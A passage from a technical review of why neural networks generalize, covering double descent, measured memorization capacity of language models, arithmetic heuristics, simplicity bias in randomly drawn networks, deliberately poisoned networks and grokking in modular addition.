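and they prove that with it, more data never increases the expected error. They prove a similar result for larger models, and experiments with convolutional networks pointed the same way. It isn't a universal law, as they also construct a dataset on which more examples hurt even with the best λ.

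Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that double descent is an edge case. They note that it generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, and suggest that ordinary regularization may be the reason. Many large language models aren't overparameterized, and a simpler explanation for those is that they never reach the threshold. (Language models trained on small sets of random strings do show a peak, as the next section explains.) Even when a tuned penalty removed the peak, larger models in these experiments were still at least as good as smaller ones, and the performance of the larger models is the part of the curve that matters for inductive bias.

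Curth and colleagues question the double descent curve itself. Belkin and colleagues had also found double descent in decision trees, where they first added leaves to one tree until it fitted the data and then added more trees and averaged them. Both steps add parameters, but in different ways. With either one alone, error follows an ordinary U or simply falls. The peak appears where the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or eliminate it by switching earlier.

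They find a similar switch hidden in minimum-norm regression. With more features than examples, its solution is identical to ordinary regression on n combinations of those features, where n is the number of examples. Extra features improve the combinations but don't add to the number of weights that the labels determine. In place of a raw parameter count, they propose an effective number of parameters:

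p = n × the average of ‖s(x)‖² over new inputs x

Here s(x) lists how much each training label contributes to the prediction at x. Averaging the k nearest neighbors gives p = n/k. In the one-observation model, p is 1/d for new inputs with random signs, but 1 at the training input, where the model repeats the label. The double descent curves for trees, boosting and regression become U-shaped when plotted against p.

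This persuasively undermines the idea that classical statistics was wrong about complexity. It accepts the effect of extra parameters and explains it as smoothing, in which the model fits each training label exactly but each label has less influence on predictions for other inputs. Curth and colleagues limit their claim to these older methods and leave open whether it applies to deep networks.

### When the same bias favors memorization

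A bias toward small norms doesn't always favor the general solution. Diffusion models, which generate images, are trained to remove noise from pictures, and they see each picture many times with different noise. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on small photographs of faces, using a fixed set of noisy copies of each. In their main example, with 2,048 photographs and eight copies of each, test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again as network size increased, but it settled above its first minimum, so the largest networks did worse than much smaller ones.

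Their explanation starts from the fact that the best possible noise remover for a finite training set pulls every noisy picture toward the training photographs. Past the threshold, the usual bias makes the network interpolate smoothly between the noisy copies it has seen, which brings it closer to this ideal and so to memorizing the training set. In a simplified model that they could solve, overfitting was benign with one noisy copy per example but already harmful with two. Early stopping reversed the result, so that larger networks had lower test loss than smaller ones.

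The classifiers and the diffusion models both became better at filling the gaps between their training points, which usually helps classifiers with new images but leads diffusion models to reproduce training images. A second descent is good evidence of an inductive bias, because all the networks past the threshold are large enough to memorize the same training data, yet they differ in test error. But a preference for smooth functions, for small weights or for functions with a large parameter-space volume could each produce the curve. Wilson favors the volume explanation, arguing that as networks grow, solutions that generalize come to vastly outnumber those that don't. If so, the bias might not depend on SGD, and networks drawn at random should show it too.

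## Language models trained on random strings

The loss-volume method gave implausibly low figures for how much the Pythia language models store per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) got a more believable figure by adapting the random-label test to language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The paper trained small models on strings of random tokens.

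Random strings make a cleaner test of memorization than random labels. Photographs keep their structure when their labels are random, and networks learn useful filters from it. But if a generator picks each token independently and uniformly from the vocabulary, neither the earlier tokens in a string nor other strings help predict the next token. On an unseen string, no model can do better on average than to treat all tokens as equally likely. A model that does better than that on its training strings must have stored something about them.

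### Counting the stored bits

With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each random token takes 11 bits, so a string of 64 tokens takes 704. The stored bits are the difference between 704 and the length of the string when the trained model encodes it:

m(x) = 704 − Σ −log₂ p(next token | earlier tokens)

A negative result counts as zero. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, encoding the string takes 64 bits, so the model has stored the other 640. Even if the model has memorized all its strings perfectly, the count can't reach the full 704, because the model can't predict which of those strings will come next. With a million memorized strings, identifying one takes about 20 bits.

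Morris and colleagues trained each model on larger and larger sets of strings and added up m over each set. Each model fitted small sets almost entirely, so the total grew with the size of the set at first, then leveled off. The researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity. For GPT-style transformers with up to 20 million parameters, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Inception needed only about a tenth of a bit per parameter to store the random CIFAR-10 labels, so it was probably well below its capacity.

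Doubling the size of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits stored per parameter.

The paper's later version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026 as *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) got a similar result with a model of 2.2 million parameters, but the amount it stored depended on how long they trained it. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and the total was still rising slowly. When they froze the model and trained only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, the add-on stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, depending on its size and its place in the network. So the 3.6-bit estimate describes one family of models under one training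 procedure and isn't a constant for all networks.

### A billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

At 3.6 bits each, a billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. That is enough for about 5 million of the random strings, or 330 million tokens. This extrapolates 50-fold from the largest model whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured. (They also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but used those to test whether an attacker can tell which texts were in the training set.)

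At an estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it is trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token. Suppose that general knowledge of language left just two bits of each token unpredictable (an illustrative figure). The training set would still contain 30 trillion bits, about a thousand times what the model can store. Such a model can memorize some passages word for word, but not its whole training set.

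### Why another estimate is two bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models on short biographies of them. Each person's details, excluding the name, take 47.6 bits. With a million people, each name adds about 7 bits because the generator picks from 160 million possible names, so the total is about 55 million bits.

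To find out how much of this a model had learned, they added up its loss on the names and the facts alone and ignored the rest of each sentence. GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached a peak of at least 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 presentations the peak was at least 1 bit. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits cost nothing, while rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. (Morris and colleagues describe the two-bit figure as an estimate from such rounding, but it comes from the loss.)

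The two figures measure different things. The 3.6 bits include any detail of a particular string, which the model may be able to reproduce only when given the string's beginning. The 2 bits include only facts. Most of the experiments presented these facts in many different wordings, and a fine-tuned model could use them to answer questions. The model also has to learn the sentence patterns, but the 2 bits don't include them.

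Sentences may not explain the whole gap, though. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on random facts without sentences. Each fact was three tokens, one each for a subject, a relation and an object. They looked for the narrowest network that could get every fact right within 40,000 presentations of each. On all but the smallest datasets, these networks stored just over 2 bits per parameter. Requiring a perfect score may lower the figure, since it rules out larger datasets that a network could have stored in part.

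| Experiment | Material stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit parameters | Random strings | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit parameters | Random strings | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, all parameters trained | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | Facts in biographies | 2 to 2.3 at the peak |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | Facts in biographies | At least 1 at the peak |
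| Basareh and colleagues | Bare random facts, all correct | 2.04 to 2.19 |

Basareh and colleagues emphasize a different result, that the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The total number of parameters grows faster, because their networks also store a list of numbers for every entity, and larger datasets have more entities. At the largest size, these lists made up 99% of the parameters.

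### When real text exceeds capacity

A model can compress real text well without having memorized it, because it can predict much of a sentence from general patterns in the language. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each trained model with a reference model trained on far more text, and counted only the bits the trained model saved beyond the reference. If a sentence takes 40 bits to encode with the reference model and 15 with the trained one, they call the 25-bit difference unintended memorization.

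Models trained on small amounts of text memorized up to about the capacity measured on random strings. As the dataset grew past that point, unintended memorization fell, and so did the number of bits stored about a typical example. Loss on unseen text followed the double descent curve, peaking near the point where the information in the dataset began to exceed the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, which helps it generalize. If so, the capacity limit would produce simplicity pressure, as in the argument by Hubinger and colleagues.

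The peak is weak evidence for that explanation, since it also appeared with random strings, which have no patterns in common. On such data, the loss on unseen strings can only fall back toward 11 bits per token as the model stops making confident wrong guesses. The fall in unintended memorization on real text is better evidence.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether models generalize only when they lack the capacity to memorize the training data. They trained small transformers on half of all possible examples of division modulo a prime number, a task that has a compact algorithm. Using random labels, they measured the models' capacity at 0.785 bits per parameter. For some primes, the smallest models that solved the task had slightly too few parameters to store the training answers, so they must have learned a shorter solution. But some larger models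 that could store all the answers also generalized without memorizing first.

Speed seems to explain this. The number of passes needed to memorize random labels was roughly

12 × e^(11.1 f)

where f is the share of the model's capacity that the labels would fill. That gives about 37 passes when they would fill a tenth of it and 3,100 when they would fill half. Limited size therefore slows memorization long before it makes it impossible, and training can reach the general solution first. In larger models memorization is faster, and this source of pressure weakens.

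Limited capacity also doesn't guarantee that a network will use the regularities in its data. Basareh and colleagues built datasets in which some facts followed from others. In one, every relation was symmetric, like "is a sibling of", so half the facts were redundant. When they tuned only the step size and batch size, the networks had to be as wide as they were for random facts. When they also tuned weight decay and the schedule for lowering the step size, narrower networks were enough for the redundant facts in all but the smallest datasets.

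### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

A model that can't store everything might still learn many partial rules instead of one algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do arithmetic this way. None of the four had extra training in arithmetic. The prompts were short calculations such as "226 − 68 =", with each number small enough to be a single token.

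They located the parts responsible by activation patching, which means running the model on one sum, replacing one component's output with its output on another sum, and measuring how the probabilities of the two answers change. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry the numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. When they kept only these components and replaced all others with their average outputs, the model retained 96% of its performance. In each of the later MLP layers, 200 neurons, about 1.5% of the layer, were enough.

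Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, or to a particular remainder or digit pattern. Three such rules could settle 226 − 68: the answer is between 150 and 180, it ends in 8, and it leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 meets all three conditions. (The combination is illustrative, and in the model each neuron only nudges the scores.)

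Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule applied to by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and affected other sums less. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules applied to the given sum, brought accuracy close to zero. This was true at every stage of training they examined, from step 23,000 to 143,000, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism.

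They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorized table. These heuristics apply beyond particular wordings. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that in three smaller Llama models, many of the same neurons handle arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and computer code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

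It isn't clear that the rules are shorter than a table of answers. A table of every addition in which both numbers and the answer lie between 0 and 1,000 would have about 500,000 entries and take about 5 million bits. The 3,200 neurons for addition in Llama3-8B have about 39 million weights. But many of those weights may not matter for addition, and the neurons may also be used for other tasks, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

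*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a more unified method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models represent a number partly by its position along a line and partly by its positions on several circles, one of which repeats every 10 numbers. To add two numbers, they combine the numbers' positions to get the positions for the sum, much like turning the hand of a clock. Small transformers trained on modular addition use a similar circuit. The method is far more compact than a table, but it doesn't work reliably in these models. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

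The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be detecting one position on the ten-number circle. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers still lack a unified explanation, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that one model could contain both heuristics and exact computation. Nikankin and colleagues caution that their models read a number like 226 as a single token, while the school method works on separate digits, so models that read one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

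## Networks drawn at random without training

Nearly all the networks discussed so far were trained by gradient descent, so their preference for simple functions could come either from training or from the architecture. To separate the two, an experimenter can skip training, draw every parameter at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat this many times. If simple functions turn up far more often than complex ones, the architecture is biased toward them even before training.

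### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, ran this experiment on a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, and one binary output. The inputs can take 2⁷ = 128 combinations of values, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, one output for each combination. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network can produce almost all of them.

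If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice. In the experiment, some functions came up again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) = 1 / (88.7 r)

The formula gives the most common function about 1.1% of all draws and the thousandth about one in 89,000. If it holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws are enough to check only about the first ten of those orders. Drawing the parameters from another distribution made little difference.

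To estimate a function's complexity, the researchers wrote out its 128 outputs in a fixed order and applied a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. This method reads a string from left to right and lists each new pattern it meets, so a repetitive string needs a short list and a string of coin tosses needs a long one. All the common functions had low complexity. That agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of Kolmogorov complexity:

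P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, and K(f) is the function's estimated complexity. The constant a sets how fast the upper bound on P(f) falls as K(f) rises, and b raises or lowers the bound for all functions. Both constants depend on the architecture but not on f. If a were 1 and b were 0, a function with a complexity of 20 bits would have a probability of at most about one in a million, and one with a complexity of 100 bits at most about one in 10³⁰.

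The bound applies to many systems that turn random inputs into outputs, provided that the rule connecting them is simple and that many inputs lead to the same output. It shows that any strong bias must favor simple functions, but not that a given network is biased, so sampling was needed to test that. It is also only an upper limit on how often a function appears, so a simple function can still be rare, as PARITY is in transformers.

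Lempel–Ziv compression detects repetition but not every kind of regularity. It would give a high complexity score to the output of a pseudorandom generator, even though a short program produces it. Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function and how often changing an input changes the output. In a more realistic test, they examined how a four-layer convolutional network with random parameters labels 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labelings had a lower critical sample ratio, the smoothness measure that Arpit and colleagues used.

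### Whether SGD finds the same functions

A random network rarely fits a training set, so a fair comparison with SGD has to leave out the draws that don't fit. If S is the training set, the probability of drawing f among the networks that fit S is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for a function that fits and zero for one that doesn't. P(S) is the combined probability of all the functions that fit.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared this probability with how often SGD finds each function. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting points and stopped each one once it got every training example right. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of test examples. Drawing random networks until enough fitted the training data would have taken far too long, so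 they estimated P(f | S) with Gaussian processes, which match random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide.

The two probabilities agreed well for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for SGD and four of its variants. The tasks included handwritten digits and film reviews. P(f | S) varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the tiny fraction of functions with the highest P(f | S). Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of the bias and that the optimizer, batch size and step size have smaller effects.

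All of these tasks had only two classes, and the comparison covers only functions that appeared in the samples. The comparison is also between functions, not the procedures inside the networks, which matters in the later dispute over whether to count functions or algorithms.

### How strong the bias has to be

These results would be more convincing if weakening the bias toward simple functions made networks generalize worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by replacing ReLUs with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. With these units, the bias weakens as the spread of the random starting weights grows. They used ten-layer networks with the same seven binary inputs and compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8.

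The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the rest. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than guessing on the other inputs. The networks with the stronger bias generalized much better than those with the weaker one when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

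The weaker bias was still enormous. The simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This was not enough because complex functions are so much more numerous. About 2ᴷ functions have complexity K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to

2ᴷ × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

When α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. When α is 0.8, the 100-bit functions together are about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as likely as the 20-bit functions. The two effects nearly canceled in the networks with a spread of 1, as in ordinary ReLU networks.

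The training data then rule out most of the complex functions. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits all m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ. For 64 examples, that is 4% for a function with 5% error and about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for one with 50% error. By combining this factor with the probability of each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the functions that SGD found, for both kinds of network and several training-set sizes.

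Larger starting weights may also change how SGD moves through parameter space, so the comparison doesn't isolate the architecture perfectly. This is less of a concern because the predictions are accurate without using any information about SGD. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also generalized worse with larger starting weights, but these networks were too large for the same calculation. The paper allows that SGD may add useful biases, especially by learning features, and suggests that much of the recent progress in large language models may come from such biases.

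### Training by guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew random networks directly instead of estimating their probabilities. Their "guess and check" method draws every parameter at random between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies all the training examples correctly, and otherwise tries again. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters, and training sets of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. A network this large can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the guessed networks did about as well on the test images as those trained by SGD.

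For that comparison, Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights of each layer to a standard size and matched networks with similar losses. They did this because a network can get every label right with little confidence and so have a high loss, as most guessed networks did. SGD would have done much better than guessing if they had not matched networks by loss. The results therefore suggest that architecture accounts for much of the generalization at a given loss, while SGD also helps by reaching a lower loss.

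Guessing quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. There are 2³² ways to assign two labels to 32 images, so a random network produces a given labeling with an average probability of one in 4.3 billion. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used gradient-free methods that search near the best network found so far. The results again resembled those of SGD, but these methods don't sample parameters evenly, so they can't show that generalizing solutions take up most of the volume.

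Later tests gave conflicting results. Pakman and colleagues describe an experiment by Peleg and Hein, also with at most 32 training images, in which guessed networks generalized worse than those trained by SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute the earlier result to the way Chiang's group initialized the networks and normalized the loss. Other simulations used larger training sets and a method borrowed from molecular dynamics. In many of the models tested, networks in most of the low-loss volume generalized at least as well as those trained by SGD.

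Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so volume becomes a count of networks. Even the smallest architecture allows 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ networks, too many to check individually, so they estimated how many have each combination of training and test accuracy. They used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations it has already visited often. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally, how strongly it avoids each one shows how common that combination is. They ran it on three architectures of up to 151,862 weights, with 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or a similar collection of clothing pictures.

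SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. The architecture may therefore supply most of the bias when data are plentiful, while the optimizer may matter more when they are scarce. This would plausibly reconcile the earlier results, but 600 images is still far fewer than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, and few practical networks have weights limited to two values.

### Which parts of a network create the bias

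Teney and colleagues drew random weights for many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. They found that neural networks have no general preference for simplicity. Each architecture favors a particular level of complexity, which depends on its components:

| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar units | Width | Other units, such as tanh and sine |
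| Small weights | Size of the biases (constants added before each unit) | Large weights |
| Layer normalization | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal values together |

(Layer normalization rescales the values in each layer to a standard mean and spread. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output.)

ReLU networks favored simple functions at every depth and weight size tested, whereas larger weights or more layers made the functions of tanh networks much more complex. This is partly because doubling the weights and biases of a ReLU layer only doubles its output, while doubling those of a tanh layer changes the shape of the function. The result fits the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, in which larger starting weights weakened the simplicity bias of tanh networks but hardly affected ReLU networks.

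Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its parameters are the strengths and positions of a fixed set of waves, and when they are random, the network's functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it is practically useless for generalization. For ordinary architectures, a network's complexity with random parameters correlated strongly with its complexity after training. Architectures that favor complex functions did better on some tasks that require such functions, such as modular arithmetic.

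If width doesn't change which functions a random network favors, as the earlier finding suggests, volume alone doesn't obviously explain why wider networks generalize better in double descent. Chiang and colleagues did find that guessed networks improved with width. But *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that guessing gets worse with width in matrix factorization, a simplified model in which training fills in a table of numbers by multiplying smaller tables together. Guessing also does provably worse than gradient descent in this model, although it improves with depth.

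### Networks trained to fail

Networks that fit their training data and generalize badly do exist, and they are easy to find by training for them. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, "poisoned" networks by minimizing

(1 − β) × (loss for wrong answers on the training set) + β × (loss for right answers on extra examples)

where β is the share of extra examples in each batch. The extra examples come from the same source as the training set, so the network learns to get the training set right and everything else wrong.

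On a task with two interlocking spirals of points, ordinary SGD reached 98.5% test accuracy. The poisoned networks fitted the training points almost perfectly but scored below 53% on the test, against 50% for guessing. Poisoning runs started from points all along SGD's path always ended at a bad solution nearby. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary ResNet18 and a poisoned one both got every training image right, but the ordinary one reached 97.1% test accuracy and the poisoned one 28.2%.

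To see why SGD avoids these solutions, the researchers measured how far they could move from each solution, in 3,000 random directions, before the loss rose above 0.1. The distances were shorter around bad solutions, and in high dimensions a small difference in distance makes a huge difference in volume. With 269,722 parameters, the size of a ResNet they trained on CIFAR-10, shrinking every distance by 10% shrinks the volume by about 12,300 orders of magnitude (a factor of 0.9²⁶⁹⁷²²). For the house numbers, Huang and colleagues estimated that the regions around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

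This supports the volume explanation, though less strongly than the figure suggests. A poisoned network has to tell its training images from the extra ones, which takes information that an ordinary network doesn't need, so we would expect fewer parameter settings to work. Also, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the volume around one solution isn't the total volume of all solutions of that kind, because many small regions can add up to a large one.

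Another experiment by Huang and colleagues distinguishes large volume from short description. They trained networks to separate red dots from blue dots arranged in rings. When there was a wide gap between the colors, the networks learned a circular boundary. When the gap was very narrow, they learned boundaries that picked out red dots individually, even though a circle would still have classified every dot correctly and is much shorter to describe. With a circular boundary in that narrow gap, slightly changing the parameters would have put many dots on the wrong side.

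Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, improved the volume measurement and applied it to larger networks. They estimated the probability that random initialization would land on one of the nearby parameter settings whose predictions differ from the trained network's by less than 0.01 nats on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They sampled more often in directions where changing the parameters has little effect on the predictions, because a few such directions can contribute most of the volume and random directions tend to miss them.

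For a Pythia language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Specifying an event that improbable takes about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter. This is a very loose description length, because it exceeds the 32 bits a parameter usually occupies and is about ten times the storage capacity that Morris and colleagues measured. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes, so comparisons between networks are more informative than the individual figures.

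One experiment compared an ordinary and a poisoned network of 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but the smaller one by the end, as expected. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on the validation images and the loss on the poison examples moved sharply apart. The proposed explanation is that poisoning at first slows all learning, and a network that has learned less takes fewer bits to describe. A large volume can therefore mean that a network has learned little, so volume is a useful guide only among networks that fit the training data about equally well.

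Despite these results, Scherlis and Belrose reject the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, in which SGD reaches each parameter setting with a probability exactly proportional to its starting probability and its fit to the data. They show in a simple model that SGD doesn't do this within a single low-loss region. They find it more plausible that SGD ends up in different regions roughly in proportion to their volume, but they don't consider any specific version of the hypothesis confirmed.

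### Why random labels still fit

This is consistent with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that networks can fit random labels, because the architecture's bias makes some functions more probable than others without ruling any out. In the formula P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S), conditioning on the training set S removes the functions that don't fit it and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

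Suppose only three functions matter, and a randomly drawn network computes them with probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻³⁰. If all three fit the real labels, a random network that fits those labels will almost certainly compute the first. If random labels rule out the first, a network that fits them will almost certainly compute the second, even though its original probability was only 10⁻²⁰. By the counting argument, a function that fits a large set of random labels is almost certain to be complex, even if networks are very strongly biased toward simple functions.

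A capacity limit has a different effect. Mingard and colleagues trained their seven-input networks on 100 of the 128 inputs and discarded every function above a chosen complexity. When the limit was below the complexity of the correct function, the networks usually couldn't fit the training data. Raising the limit above that complexity had little effect on the error of networks with the stronger bias, but steadily increased the error of an unbiased learner. This is direct evidence that a network can generalize without a tight capacity limit, because being able to express more complex functions does little harm if the network rarely produces them.

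The architecture's bias doesn't explain how SGD reaches such improbable functions. The average probability that a randomly drawn network produces a given ten-class labeling of the CIFAR-10 training set is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, so nobody could find a network that fits random labels by drawing networks at random. SGD can find one with only a moderate increase in training time because it follows the gradient. The results on random networks are therefore evidence about which fitting solutions SGD tends to reach, not about whether it can find one.

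When only some labels are wrong, a network can fit them and still follow the general rule elsewhere. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of this for ReLU networks drawn at random from all those that fit the data. Suppose a small network with w units per layer computes the correct rule, and the large network has D layers of W units. The large network can copy the small one by using w units in each layer. Only the weights leading into those units have to be about right, roughly wWD in total, and the others can take almost any value. If each of the wWD weights has a chance of 1/q of being close enough, the share of parameter settings that compute the rule is at least about

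q^(−wWD)

A network with error above ε fits n correctly labeled examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Once εn is well above wWD ln q, such networks are therefore rare among those that fit the examples.

For corrupted labels, the proof adds a narrow spike to the small network at each wrongly labeled example. The spikes change the output at those examples but affect few new inputs, much as in benign overfitting. They show that many parameter settings fit the wrong labels and follow the rule almost everywhere else, but the random network doesn't need to contain such spikes.

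The theorem explains how memorized exceptions and a general rule can coexist without SGD, but its guarantees are weak for realistic networks. With w = 5, W = 100 and D = 10, 5,000 of the network's roughly 100,000 weights have to be right. Even if q were only 16 and the theorem's other constants didn't matter, guaranteeing an error below 10% would take about 140,000 correctly labeled examples. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly Wε, which at W = 100 reaches 100% when 1% of the labels are wrong.

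## Modular addition, where a network first memorizes and then finds an algorithm

Madhow and Wang's theorem allows for a network that holds both exceptions and a general rule, but in most trained networks nobody can tell which weights store the exceptions and which implement the rule. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic are easier to interpret. They often memorize their training examples early and learn a general procedure much later, which produces a delayed jump in test accuracy called grokking. Researchers have recovered this procedure from the weights.

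Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this delayed generalization in *Grokking* (2022), using transformers with about 400,000 parameters. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. One network learned to divide modulo 97 from half of all possible equations. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 follows 4. The network got nearly all its training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and neared 100% only after almost a million steps.

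Storing the training answers takes about 31,000 bits, or 0.08 bits per parameter. That is a tenth of the capacity that Song and Ye measured in small transformers on a similar task, so the network had plenty of room for a lookup table of the answers when it found the algorithm.

Grokking took longer with less data. When the task was to combine rearrangements of five objects and the training set held 25–30% of the equations, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. Networks never generalized on some operations. For example, they only memorized x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the equations. That formula is hardly longer than the ones the networks did learn, so a short description isn't enough for training to find a rule, at least within the steps allowed.

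### The procedure in the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. There are 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and each answer takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits. The network trained on 30% of the pairs, so a table of its training answers takes about 26,000 bits. (A table that exploits the fact that a + b equals b + a needs about 22,000.)

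The trained network turns addition into rotation:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b likewise, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This places each number on a circle.
2. It combines them using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching rule for sines, which gives the position of the sum.
3. For every possible answer c it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
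4. It repeats this for several values of k, adds up the results and favors the c with the highest total.

Wrapping around takes no extra work, because adding 113 to a number turns it through k full circles and back to the same point.

The network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely be enough, because with k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1. With all five weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 and the correct answer scores 5.

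Picking five of the 56 distinct frequencies takes 22 bits, and the rest of the procedure is a few lines of code. The length of this description doesn't depend on the number of training examples, whereas the table grows by 6.8 bits per example.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in those scores, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed those frequencies from the last hidden layer, the network did worse than guessing. Four networks with other random starting weights used the same procedure, each with its own three or four frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network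 that had learned modular addition from pictures.

### From memorizing to calculating

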